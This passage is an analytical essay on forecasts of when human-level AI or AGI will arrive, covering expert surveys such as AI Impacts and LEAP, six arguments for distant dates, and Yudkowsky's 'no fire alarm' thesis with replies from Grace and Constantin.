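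Neither method is obviously right. The mean barely changes when an answer moves from 1% to 0.1%, a tenfold difference. The geometric mean of the odds would reflect that difference, but many respondents gave chances of exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can determine the whole result. Averaging the years doesn't work, because the mean answer for an even chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years. Adamczewski preferred the median but had very low confidence that it was an improvement.

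For both questions, the combined forecast reaches 50% in about the same year whether he uses his methods or the original ones, so the choice of statistical method doesn't explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL. The later part of the forecast is much less stable. Under the original method, the FAOL forecast doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

That late date reflects a split among the respondents. For 2080 and 2100, the answers about FAOL form two clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. The median date of 2116 therefore poorly describes what most individuals think. It is roughly the year when the average of the two groups' answers reaches 50%, and it can move by a decade or more if a few percent of respondents switch groups. This may partly explain why the FAOL date has changed so much between surveys.

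Adamczewski treated the two questions as two ways of asking the same thing. He combined the answers with equal weight, which gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He would rather people quoted the 20% and 80% dates than the 50% date, and he would also like them to see how much the respondents disagree. A quarter of them put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

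Using the combined figure stops people from picking whichever half of the survey suits them. But 2073 depends on weighting the questions equally. If one question misled people, half the weight is on bad answers, and Adamczewski was only moderately confident that combining the questions was an improvement.

Articles that quote a date from these surveys tend to choose the one for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) over the later one for full automation of labor (FAOL). Among twenty articles that cited the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for either. Six of these mentioned only HLMI, and one mentioned both. AI Impacts had done much the same with its previous survey. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gave a headline wait of 37 years and admitted that it was "biasedly" leaving out the FAOL answers. Most readers who have heard that AI researchers expect human-level AI around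 the middle of this century probably don't know that the same surveys also produced dates in the next century.

### A panel with a different question

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about AGI. The panel consists of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happens, expected it by 2050. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a date of 2047.

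LEAP's definition of AGI is demanding. A commercially available system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. It can cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. This is easier than HLMI in some ways, since it leaves out physical work and allows the machine to be more expensive than the person. But few people are better than nine-tenths of professionals in even one occupation. (A footnote in the same article describes the milestone differently, as outperforming the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

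A lower bar gives very different results. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the technology site Cybernews. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. About 22% of the researchers thought AGI already existed, another 24% expected it within two years, and only 4% thought it impossible. The sample is small and may not represent the field, but a fifth of any group of researchers would be very unlikely to say in 2026 that LEAP's requirements had already been met.

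LEAP also asks what its panellists will agree on, since somebody has to decide whether the forecast has come true. The 80% is therefore not quite the probability that AGI will exist, because AGI could exist while half the panel still denied it, or the panel could declare it too early. An earlier LEAP report overlooked a similar distinction when it presented 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress. That figure was the panellists' average estimate of what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the wording after criticism, in which a writer called titotal seems to have played an important part.

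The date of 2050 is also easy to misread. The institute's own heading gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", but the panel gave that date on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, which it thought only 80% likely. To get the overall chance by a given year, one has to multiply by 0.8:

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
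| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall median is the year in which the last column reaches 50%. This happens when the middle column reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%, halfway between its values for 2050 and 2065. If the chance rises steadily between those dates, the overall median is about 2057 or 2058. This is approximate because different experts may have given the median answers to the two questions. But the panel's forecast implies a less than 50% chance of AGI by 2050.

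The seventy-year mark, 2096, falls just before LEAP's cut-off of 2099. The panel's answers leave 20% for later years, plus at most another 2% or so for the last few years before the cut-off. The typical LEAP expert therefore gives about a one in five chance that the panel won't have recognised AGI within seventy years. That includes the chance that AGI never comes, or that it comes and the panel fails to agree, so the chance that AGI arrives, but only after seventy years or more, should be somewhat lower.

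The 2023 HLMI answers and Adamczewski's combined forecast use different definitions, but both give slightly more than a 20% chance that human-level AI will not arrive by 2096. Only the FAOL answers, taken alone, put the chance of a wait of seventy years or more above 50%. LEAP's experts may be too cautious about the near term. They expected AI to complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and a model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

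## What arguments are offered for a date so far off?

Surveys collect dates but mostly leave out the reasons for them. People who publish their reasons for thinking human-level AI is far off tend to use one or more of six arguments: fundamental discoveries are missing, present methods won't scale, machines still lack ordinary physical skill, earlier forecasts of imminent AI failed, extraordinary change is rare, and new technology spreads slowly. Most of these people are arguing against a date in the next few years, and few say when they do expect human-level AI.

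### Fundamental discoveries are missing

One of the most confident versions of this argument comes from Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. She gives AGI significantly less than a 0.1% chance of arriving by 2032, and considers it less likely than Jill Stein of the Green Party winning the US presidency in 2028. Her reasoning is roughly this:

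1. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, won't become AGI, however large companies make them.
2. A better approach will replace them eventually, but nobody knows what it is or how long it will take to find.
3. Even if somebody found it soon, going from the first idea to a working AGI would almost certainly take more than seven years.
4. AGI by 2032 is therefore extremely unlikely.

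The claim about seven years drew the best reply. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked readers to imagine being told in 2018 what would happen to LLMs over the next seven years. In 2018 they were the subject of a paper or two that almost nobody took seriously. By 2025 companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on them, researchers had posted 40,000 papers about them, and the models could pass PhD qualifying exams and solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Anyone who heard this in 2018 would have called it extremely unlikely. Byrnes added that the next approach would start with far more computing power and better software than LLMs did.

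Bouchard answered that LLMs still weren't AGI after those seven years, so the example shows only that a lot can happen in that time. Another commenter, titotal, pointed out that engineers have tuned much of today's software to today's approach, and some of it wouldn't carry over to a different one. Both objections are fair. But putting the chance below one in a thousand requires being almost certain that seven years is too short, and the history of LLMs makes that hard.

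Such a low figure is also hard to reconcile with the claim that discoveries are unpredictable. Bouchard cites the physicist David Deutsch's point that to know a future discovery is already to have made it. If that is right, nobody can confidently place the missing discovery fifty years away or rule out next year, which is a reason for a wide spread of dates.

Her numbers don't fit together well. She says she is more than 95% confident that the chance of AGI by 2032 is below 0.1%. Suppose she is exactly 95% confident, and that in the other 5% of cases the chance is 10%. The overall chance is then at least 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%, five times her upper limit. To keep it under 0.1%, she would have to believe that the chance averages less than 2% in the cases where she is wrong.

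Even someone who expected a seventy-year wait could easily give a higher figure than hers for 2032. If the yearly chance of AGI starts at zero and rises steadily, and the median wait is seventy years, the chance of AGI within the first seven years is about 0.7%.

Bouchard doesn't give a median. She says there is "no telling" how long it will take to find the new approach, and elsewhere she has allowed for significantly more than a century or significantly less. She has also said that the missing discoveries could easily take many decades. That is true, but one would want a record of comparable discoveries to show that they probably will, and her post doesn't include one.

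Bouchard's remarks about hardware come closer to supporting a very late date. A commonly quoted estimate is that the brain does about 10^18 operations a second, roughly as many as one of the three largest supercomputers. She also mentions a much more pessimistic estimate, under which matching the brain would take between 300 and 300 billion times as much electricity as the United States uses. If that estimate were right and AGI had to match the brain's computation, seventy years might be optimistic. But the top of the range is a billion times the bottom, and Bouchard says only that she hopes the estimate is wrong. Byrnes thinks the brain needs much less computation than today's LLMs.

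Bouchard's definition of AGI requires a machine to match people in reliability, adaptability and originality, and to learn from as few examples as they do. A machine that did every job better and more cheaply than people, but needed a million examples to learn each one, would count as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), though not as AGI by her definition. So some of the upheaval people worry about could come before AGI as she defines it.

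### Present methods will not scale

Far more people share Bouchard's doubts about LLMs than share her confidence about 2032. Those who share her doubts usually cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field. In the survey, conducted for a report on the future of AI research, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025).

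Journalists have often simplified this. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* describes the 76% as researchers who doubt that scaling up large language models will lead to AGI. The survey question was broader, covering all current approaches, but it was only about scaling them up. A researcher who expected AGI in 2030 from current methods plus one new idea should have answered "unlikely".

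The 76% may also be based on fewer people than the survey's 475 respondents, who chose which topics to answer questions about. The questions on robots and other embodied AI were answered by 31% of them, and those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality* by 36%. The percentages in the chapter on ethics and safety seem consistent with about 160 people answering. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% is a percentage of roughly 150 to 170 people, though AGI may well have been a more popular topic.

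More importantly, the question was about whether scaling would be enough, not about when human-level AI would arrive. In a much larger survey in December 2024, while the panel behind the AAAI report was at work, AI researchers gave HLMI even odds of existing by 2042. If the two groups had similar views, many researchers must have doubted that scaling would be enough and still thought it fairly likely that machines would be able to do every task within twenty years.

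Some academics argue that scaling will fail. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that people do most of the work for current models by providing well-structured problems, the architecture and the training data, which leaves only simple computations for the model. He concludes that "current and foreseeable" generative models can't reach AGI, but this doesn't rule out systems that nobody foresees yet. Sublime (2025), in *The AI Race*, comes closer to dismissing the threat from AGI. He argues that deep neural networks are poor candidates for AGI, so any threat from the AI race must come from the limitations, uses and lack of regulation of current systems. Even if he is right about neural networks, the threat from AGI is remote only if a better candidate is also remote.

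Several claims about what LLMs can't do no longer hold up. In October 2025 Bouchard wrote that LLMs had not yet come up with a novel scientific discovery or theoretical insight. She also didn't expect them to improve rapidly at "agentic" tasks, in which they use a computer to do something. Thirteen months later, in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) listed a computer-checked proof that appears to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, and thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities that AI systems had found in widely used software. A mathematician at Anthropic had just announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude, which others had independently verified. The length of software task that the best models can complete half the time had been doubling every three to four months since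 2024.

Bouchard had argued that LLMs do well on tests largely by memorising answers, but a model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had found. She also complained that tests only cover tasks where success is simple enough for software to grade. That complaint still has some force, because a computer can check a formal proof but not most of what a manager or a nurse does.

Roitblat could reply that a mathematician also worked on the Riemann proof. He would find it harder to answer METR's best guess that AI caused most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, because improving the models is the part of the work he assigns to people. METR also ran the earlier study that Bouchard cites, in which an AI assistant made programmers 19% less productive.

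Other gaps may well remain. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the AAAI report described AI systems as struggling with long-term planning, unable to learn continuously and lacking the memory for particular events that people have. The longer software tasks suggest that planning has improved. Neither those tasks nor the new proofs show that a model can learn a job over several months, as a new employee does.

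In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Scott Alexander replies to the more general idea that AI is about to stop improving. He accepts that progress will level off at some point, but sees no compelling reason to expect this now, or just before AI reaches human level. In 2019, 2022 and 2023, the psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that AI would get much more intelligent. Critics' examples in 2022 included GPT-3's failure to add one trophy to two, a sum GPT-4 could do easily. This is a good reply to anyone who puts the ceiling just above whatever current systems can do. But it doesn't show that the ceiling is above human level, and it relies on past improvement continuing.

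A better reason to expect a slowdown is that companies may run short of data and money. Bouchard cites the research group Epoch AI, whose median estimate is that LLMs will run out of training data in 2028. Epoch also expects growth in computing power to slow because of its cost. Progress showed no sign of slowing by November 2026, when even Toby Ord's sceptical reading of METR's evidence was that it had sped up by a factor of 1.4. A slowdown could still come, and if AGI then needed another few rounds of improvement at the slower pace, the argument would support a wait of ten or twenty years, but a wait of seventy would require progress almost to stop.

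People made similar arguments before LLMs became famous. AI Impacts' 2019 *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* lists them, and defines current methods as known techniques that involve no "qualitatively new ideas". By that definition, the arguments imply only that AGI needs at least one qualitatively new idea.

Some of the best-known critics of LLMs think the missing ideas could come soon. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), both think LLMs are inadequate. So do François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles for testing AI, and Jeff Hawkins, who founded the brain-inspired AI company Numenta. Each has his own idea of what should replace or supplement LLMs, and by 2025 each had commented on how long that might take.

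| Critic | Preferred approach | Time he has given |
|---|---|---|
| Chollet | Program synthesis, in which a system writes programs to solve new problems | About 5 years, revised from about 10 |
| Hawkins | Copying the columns of the brain's cortex | A few years, "optimistically" |
| LeCun | New kinds of deep learning | 5 to 10 years if everything goes well; in another interview, at least a decade and probably much more |
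| Sutton | Reinforcement learning | 25% chance by 2030 of "understanding intelligence" |

These dates are weak evidence that AGI is close. The four approaches are so different that most of them are probably wrong, and researchers have an obvious reason to be optimistic about their own. LeCun said it was almost certain that not everything would go well. His "probably much more" than a decade could in principle mean seventy years, but he didn't say so, and the others plainly think AGI could come much sooner. So someone who cites these four against LLMs can't also cite them for a date near the end of the century.

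### Machines lack ordinary physical skill

LeCun returned to a different argument on 22 November 2026, two days after the announcement about the Riemann hypothesis. Elon Musk had responded to the proof by declaring that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that there is still no "level-5" autonomous driving, meaning a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could (NDTV, 2026). He said that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, while companies have billions of hours of training data, and that no robot comes close to what an 8-year-old can do without prior training.

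One argument for a distant date is that human-level intelligence includes the ability to act competently in the physical world, and machines are still far from that ability despite having vastly more data than any child. Its proponents conclude that machines lack something basic, however good they are at mathematics.

The AAAI report's chapter on embodied AI explains what might be missing. Text leaves out much of the common sense that writers assume their readers share, and watching a video doesn't teach a system how to act. A robot can try something, see what happens and correct its model of cause and effect. But the chapter adds that a body isn't strictly necessary for learning about causes, and that there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to building robots with human-level abilities. Researchers may already have some or even most of the building blocks.

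LeCun's facts are mostly right if taken literally. Self-driving cars already carry paying passengers, and one person who replied to him called them superhuman, but they aren't level 5 because they operate only in chosen areas. Another reply was that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. That is fair, but it only narrows the gap in training data. Seventeen years of waking life is about 100,000 hours, and a company with billions of hours of driving data has at least ten thousand times as much.

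Needing more data might not delay AGI by much if companies can get the data, and it makes no difference under definitions that leave out physical work. For example, AI could meet the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's definition while robots were still clumsier than cats, but HLMI would not arrive until robots improved.

Alexander thinks AI's uneven abilities are temporary, because if AI keeps improving in general, it will eventually exceed people even at the things it is relatively bad at. He cites a finding by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores, so models that are better at one thing tend to be better at others. However, his examples of those benchmarks are grammar, trivia and software engineering. A common factor in work that people do at a keyboard is little evidence of whether robots' hands will improve at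 the same rate.

LeCun's post gives no date for when robots will catch up. If robots' skills improve steadily but more slowly than AI's other skills, it is easy to imagine a gap of ten or twenty years between AI that can do office work and AI that can do all work. A seventy-year gap is much harder to defend, because AI that could do all remote work could also do much of the research needed to build better robots.

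### Earlier forecasts of imminent AI failed

Bouchard lists predictions that she says went wrong. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to automate all radiology jobs by 2021. Many people in the car industry expected self-driving vehicles to be widespread long before now, and at least one of their companies, Cruise, no longer exists. She concludes that people should be sceptical when they hear that AI will soon do things much harder than coding, radiology or driving. The field's early history contains more examples of over-optimism.

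This is a good reason to discount enthusiasts' predictions. If they would have predicted imminent AGI whether or not it was close, their predictions are not evidence of when it will come. But discounting them only returns us to what we would have believed without them, and gives us no reason to think AGI is far off.

The list also counts a forecast as a failure whether it is wrong by one year or by a hundred, although only the second error would support a wait of seventy years. Sceptics have been wrong too. Williams mentions a 2022 forecasting tournament in which superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. By the same reasoning, people should be sceptical of claims that something is beyond AI for the foreseeable future. Taken alone, the argument from failed forecasts therefore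 supports no date, and it should make anyone who uses it less sure of both early and late dates.

### Extraordinary change is rare

Williams describes three beliefs common among people who work on AI safety: AI will automate most AI research within a few years, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. He is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, partly because "crazy things rarely happen" and extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. These beliefs together imply the largest and fastest transformation in history, so he thinks they should start from a low probability.

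*The basic argument for AI safety* says that nobody can be confident that artificial superintelligence is more than a decade away, and that a reasonable person should give it at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years. A commenter on the post objected that superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, so the chance of its arriving in any one of them is very small.

The estimated chance for each decade depends on how many past decades one counts, which is largely a matter of choice. The argument also works only if the decades are alike. In the 1950s a few dozen people worked on AI with computers weaker than a modern watch, while companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it. If human-level AI is possible at all, it is much more likely to arrive in a decade when people are trying this hard.

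Rarity also doesn't clearly favour a late date over an early one. The arrival of superintelligence would be as unprecedented in 2096 as in 2030. The rarity of such events is a reason to doubt any particular date, and perhaps to doubt that superintelligence will arrive at all, but it is no reason to choose the end of the century. The argument works better against a rapid change, because a change that takes twenty years is less extraordinary than the same change in two, and Williams directs his scepticism mainly at the next few years.

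Williams also acknowledges that none of the reasons for scepticism that he knows of is conclusive. Sceptics therefore have to accept that their opponents may be right, and he thinks this should weigh heavily in what societies decide to do. At most, the reasons show that progress will be slower, more uneven and less dramatic than enthusiasts expect, and the best of them are compatible with progress in the direction enthusiasts expect. Williams gives no date, and nothing he accepts supports telling people that the matter can wait for seventy years.

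A low starting probability can also rise with evidence, and there is now a good deal of it. The story Byrnes told about LLMs would have sounded crazy in 2018, but it happened. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis by 2026 would have sounded even crazier in 2022, when GPT-3 was struggling with questions about trophies.

### New technology spreads slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known defenders of the view that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Adoption depends on how fast people, organisations and laws can change, and it is particularly slow where mistakes are dangerous. They therefore expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades. Williams counts Narayanan among the responsible sceptics,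 who accept that AI's abilities are improving rapidly.

This may be the best supported of the six arguments, given how slowly electricity changed American factories. But it is about AI's effects and doesn't show when AGI will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about how slowly AI will change hospitals and law firms even if a machine that could do all their work existed next year.

Slow adoption also undermines one of Bouchard's arguments. She thinks economic usefulness is the best test of what AI can do, and in 2025 she found so little of it that she thought saying LLMs can do "almost nothing" was closer to the truth than saying they can do almost anything. But if firms take years to reorganise around a new technology, we should expect disappointing early results even from a very capable system. It is inconsistent to treat low productivity gains as proof that AI is weak while holding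 that capable AI would take decades to show up in the productivity figures. The test has also become less favourable to her, since Williams describes AI as perhaps the fastest-growing industry in history.

Some serious risks from AI don't depend on widespread adoption, so slow adoption is not enough reason to put off worrying about them. An attacker can use an AI system to find vulnerabilities in a hospital's software whether or not the hospital has adopted AI, and a company can use its own models to build better ones without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt them.

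## Do present difficulty and social pressure produce the long dates?

None of these six arguments leads to a date seventy years away, yet many AI researchers have given one. In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that long dates mostly come from how hard researchers find their own work and what their colleagues will respect, not from a real forecast of progress.

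### Yudkowsky's diagnosis

The heads of AI laboratories who wrote popular articles at the time tended to give the same reasons for thinking AGI was decades away. They didn't know how to build it with present technology, they had to spend long hours adjusting their systems to get any impressive result, and they saw every day how stupid those systems still were. Yudkowsky suspects they were estimating how long AGI would take to build with the tools they already had.

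Those tools improve quickly. Yudkowsky asked people on Twitter how many years pass before one computer science graduate can do in a week what the entire field could previously do with neural networks. The most common answer was five. A leading researcher's work never gets easier, though, because her employer pays her a high salary to do what a student can't do in a week. Her work would feel about as hard two years before AGI as fifty years before, so its difficulty is a poor guide to when AGI will arrive.

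Yudkowsky also argues that progress depends on the best knowledge in the field, not the average. The first team to build AGI will know things that most researchers don't, so an ordinary researcher's inability to see how to build it says little about when that team will succeed. Even leading researchers can misjudge the timing, as Wilbur Wright did when he put powered flight fifty years away, two years before he flew.

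AI had been through several rounds of hype and disappointment, so a scientist who played down the latest excitement sounded responsible. Yudkowsky thinks much of the talk about distant AGI was a way of winning approval for this. He thinks the speakers had no model of how machine learning would progress, not even a mistaken one, and he takes the gap of decades between the answers to two versions of the same survey question as a sign of this.

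The point about tools is good, but it proves less than it seems to. The five-year figure came from people whose credentials Yudkowsky didn't know. It may well be right about how soon an achievement becomes easy to repeat, but the date of AGI depends on how long people take to do something for the first time. Poor tools also don't always make researchers pessimistic. The six people in AI Impacts' collection who made predictions before 1980 had far worse computers than those of 2017, yet they all expected human-level AI within thirty years, presumably because they had not yet found out which parts were hard.

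### The two-year question

Yudkowsky's main evidence that the experts had no model comes from a conference panel of famous AI researchers. Most of the panelists had agreed that AGI was very far off, while two kept quiet. During audience questions, Yudkowsky asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do with AI within two years.

After a silence, two panellists answered, much more tentatively than they had spoken about AGI. One said that a robot wouldn't put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other chose Winograd schemas, sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the computer has to work out what "it" refers to. Guessing between the two possible answers scores 50%, and the best recent result was between 50% and 60%. The panellist felt confident that nobody would get 80% or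 90% within two years. A few months later, the best result jumped to about 70%.

Both forecasts seem to have been right. The two years ended around the start of 2019, when the best systems still scored roughly 70% on Winograd schemas, but a language model passed 90% that summer. The dishes took longer. By the mid-2020s robotics companies were releasing videos of robots emptying dishwashers, although a video doesn't show how often the robot breaks plates.

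Yudkowsky reasons that anyone who knows what will be impossible in ten years must also know some things that will be impossible in two, and should have examples ready. That is true, but he asked for the *least* impressive example, which is much harder to identify. A running coach can be sure that a beginner won't finish a marathon in two and a half hours next spring without knowing the slowest time that is beyond the beginner's reach. Similarly, the panellists could have been sure that AGI was more than ten years away and still had no idea of the limit of what AI could do by 2019.

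The panelists also had an ordinary reason to keep quiet. Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, was present, and Yudkowsky jokes that everyone knew Hassabis would have his company do anything they named too carelessly. The story is also only one person's account of one panel.

Still, the silence weakens the case for dismissing the subject, because dismissing it requires near-certainty about the next decade or two, and these experts hesitated when asked about the next two years. They probably should have given a wide range of dates, but nothing in the episode shows that the middle of that range should have been early.

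### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky uses an experiment from Latané and Darley (1968), *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, to explain how a group of intelligent people could sit still in the face of danger. According to a psychology textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, participants filled in a questionnaire in a small room, either alone or with two other people. After a few minutes the experimenters began to release white smoke through a vent in the wall and watched through a one-way mirror as it filled the room.

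Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When a student sat with two actors whom the experimenters had told to look unconcerned, only 10% did. There were also eight groups of three real participants, and somebody reported the smoke in only three of these. If each person in a group had been as likely to act as a person alone, at least one of the three would have reported it in

1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

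of groups. The actual figure was 38%. Eight groups is a small number, but luck could hardly produce a difference that large.

Yudkowsky argues that nobody wants to look frightened, so each person tries to appear calm and sees only other people who appear calm. A fire alarm gets people to leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so leaving is no longer embarrassing. He predicts that AGI will have no such alarm, because people will be able to dispute every sign that it is near.

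But the experiment tested whether people act. None of the students had to estimate when a fire would start, so the result is more relevant to what people do about a forecast than to the forecast itself. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a thought experiment in which you give AGI a 50% chance within some number of years but feel too uncertain to do anything about it. If you would feel comfortable acting once everyone else gave the same chance and agreed on what to do, your hesitation wasn't really about the date.

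It is also unclear whether the students were hiding fear. Grace (2021) quotes Latané and Darley's interviews with them afterwards. Those who hadn't reported the smoke said they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many took it for steam or air-conditioning vapour. Two, from different groups, thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly, and this didn't bother them. Almost all said they had paid little attention to the other people. Latané and Darley concluded that being with others had changed what the students thought the smoke was. If something similar happens to AI researchers, those who say AGI is far off sincerely believe it, and they would say the same in an anonymous survey.

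Grace also asks whether the groups were the ones who made the mistake. Three people who all doubt that the smoke means fire have more evidence than one person does, and in this case there was no fire. She thinks the fear of looking scared is real but probably only part of a broader reluctance to stand out, which also makes it hard to wear a cape in public or be the first to dance. If that reluctance is the main social pressure on forecasts, it pushes them toward whatever the forecaster's peers expect. It would have made dates later on a panel of sceptics in 2017, but would make them earlier today in an office where everyone expects superintelligence next year.

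Real fire alarms don't get people to leave as reliably as the analogy requires. In a later filmed version of the experiment, an alarm was also sounding, and people sitting with actors stayed where they were. Grace points out that societies have often become worried without any single alarm. Concern about the ozone layer and about genetic engineering began with a few scientists and spread as evidence accumulated. She expects opinion about AI to change in much the same way, though perhaps too slowly.

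Both have been partly right so far. According to *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, AI has now passed the benchmarks that people once proposed as alarms, and few took this as a sign that AGI was imminent. But researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and ChatGPT came out between the two. Researchers were evidently willing to revise their dates, although people who were only repeating what sounded respectable could also have moved once respectable opinion did.

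### What researchers think their colleagues think

If researchers gave long dates because they wished to sound sober, they should have been less sceptical in private than they appeared to one another. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) tested something close to this in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey about natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. In May and June 2022, they asked 327 active researchers whether they agreed with a series of statements, and what share of their colleagues would agree.

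One statement was that existing techniques, with the data and computing power that could become available this century, would be enough to solve any important practical problem in NLP. The respondents expected 47% of their colleagues to agree, but only 17% did. This was the largest error in the survey, and it is the opposite of what we would expect from Yudkowsky's account. Researchers were more sceptical about scaling than they thought their field was. Michael and colleagues suggest that the popular discussion of large models didn't reflect what most of the field thought, probably because the enthusiasts were more vocal.

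The respondents judged one another's views on AGI itself fairly well. Of those surveyed, 58% agreed that NLP researchers should make understanding its development and risks a significant priority, and 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards it. Their guesses about their colleagues were similarly divided. These results don't suggest that the field was full of people who secretly expected AGI soon and thought they were alone.

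The survey has limits. It took place five years after Yudkowsky's essay, so the mood may have changed. About 5% of the researchers who qualified responded, and Americans and Twitter users were probably overrepresented. Michael and colleagues deliberately left AGI undefined and didn't ask for dates. If being around others changes what people sincerely believe, as it seems to have done in the smoke experiment, comparing private opinions with public ones won't reveal the effect.

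One survey result is compatible with Yudkowsky's explanation. Of those who thought AGI was an important concern, 74% also thought the field was making significant progress towards it, compared with 37% of the others. The natural reading is that people care less about AGI when they think it is remote. But some may play down the progress because they would rather work on something else, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

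Anyone who claims to know what AI researchers really think, including Yudkowsky, should be careful. Respondents who were completely confident in their guesses about their colleagues were off by an average of 20.9 percentage points, compared with 18.5 for those who were only slightly confident.

### Constantin's reply

Sarah Constantin, who was then working on applications of machine learning, expected AGI later than Yudkowsky did and wrote a reply to his essay. She agreed that people could already do useful work on AI safety, so she was not using her long forecast to dismiss that work. She also had reasons for the forecast that were unrelated to social approval. Performance on the benchmarks she had looked at mostly rose in step with computing power, one area at a time, which made her doubt that the ideas of recent decades had contributed much. Systems were very weak at applying what they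 had learned on one problem to another. She also thought intelligence would need something closer to concepts than the pattern recognition of existing neural networks.

She also had an answer on peak knowledge. A secret project could be far ahead of the published research, but seeing no sign of one is weak evidence that none exists. New papers surprised her by how much was possible about as often as by how little, which she wouldn't have expected if the leading groups had been hiding much better methods. This check was reasonable in 2017 but is less useful now that the leading AI companies publish less of their work.

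Constantin conceded that most of her reasons came without a timeline and that her guesses contradicted one another when people pressed her for numbers. Her one confident claim was that strong AI would not arrive in five to ten years using only concepts from papers published by 2017.

The period covered by that claim ends in about a year, and the claim came closer to being wrong than it must have seemed at the time. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came out in June 2017, a few months before she wrote, so it counts as one of the old concepts. It is debatable whether the methods that companies have added since then are new concepts.

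Someone can also be confident that AGI won't come within ten years and still have a very wide forecast. One person who replied to Constantin said he had spread his probability almost evenly over the next century, with 5% left for later. That gives a little under 10% for the first ten years, and about a one in three chance of a wait longer than seventy. So Constantin is a counterexample to the idea that people with long forecasts are only performing for their colleagues, but she also illustrates what Yudkowsky said about missing models.

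### Pressure towards early dates

Rewards other than approval favour early dates. A company raising money to build AGI gains if investors think AGI is close, which is why many academics treat executives' dates as marketing. Researchers who warn about AI find it easier to raise money and recruit people if the danger seems near. Yudkowsky's own institute, MIRI, depends on donors who think its work is urgent.

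This makes his argument about peak knowledge awkward to apply. The people who know most about the leading systems now work for the companies that build them, so they also have some of the strongest reasons to exaggerate.

AI Impacts found that surveys gave dates about a decade later than public predictions did, which also suggests a pull towards early dates. For example, the AI researchers Alexander Kruel interviewed had a median of 2062, compared with 2051 for AI researchers' public statements. A survey at a 2009 AGI conference gave 2040, compared with 2033 for AGI researchers' public statements. The AGI researchers Kruel interviewed were an exception, with a slightly earlier date of 2031.

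The largest difference, 23 years, comes from a survey of people outside the field and is doubtful. AI Impacts gives 2062 as the median of that group's public predictions in this comparison, but 2101 elsewhere on the same page. If 2101 is used, the survey date would be earlier than the public predictions. Without this case, the differences are 11, 7 and −2 years, so a decade looks like a slight overestimate. But public statements sometimes mention a later year than the speaker's real median, which would hide part of the gap.

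The comparison doesn't show that speaking in public changes anyone's date, since the gap could come entirely from who chooses to speak. But if pressure to sound sober were the strongest influence on public statements, we would expect them to give later dates than the surveys, and mostly they don't.

A less commercial explanation for early dates is the Maes-Garreau law, the idea that people predict AI will arrive within their own lifetimes. The MIRI data seemed to count against it, since the correlation between age and expected wait was −0.017.

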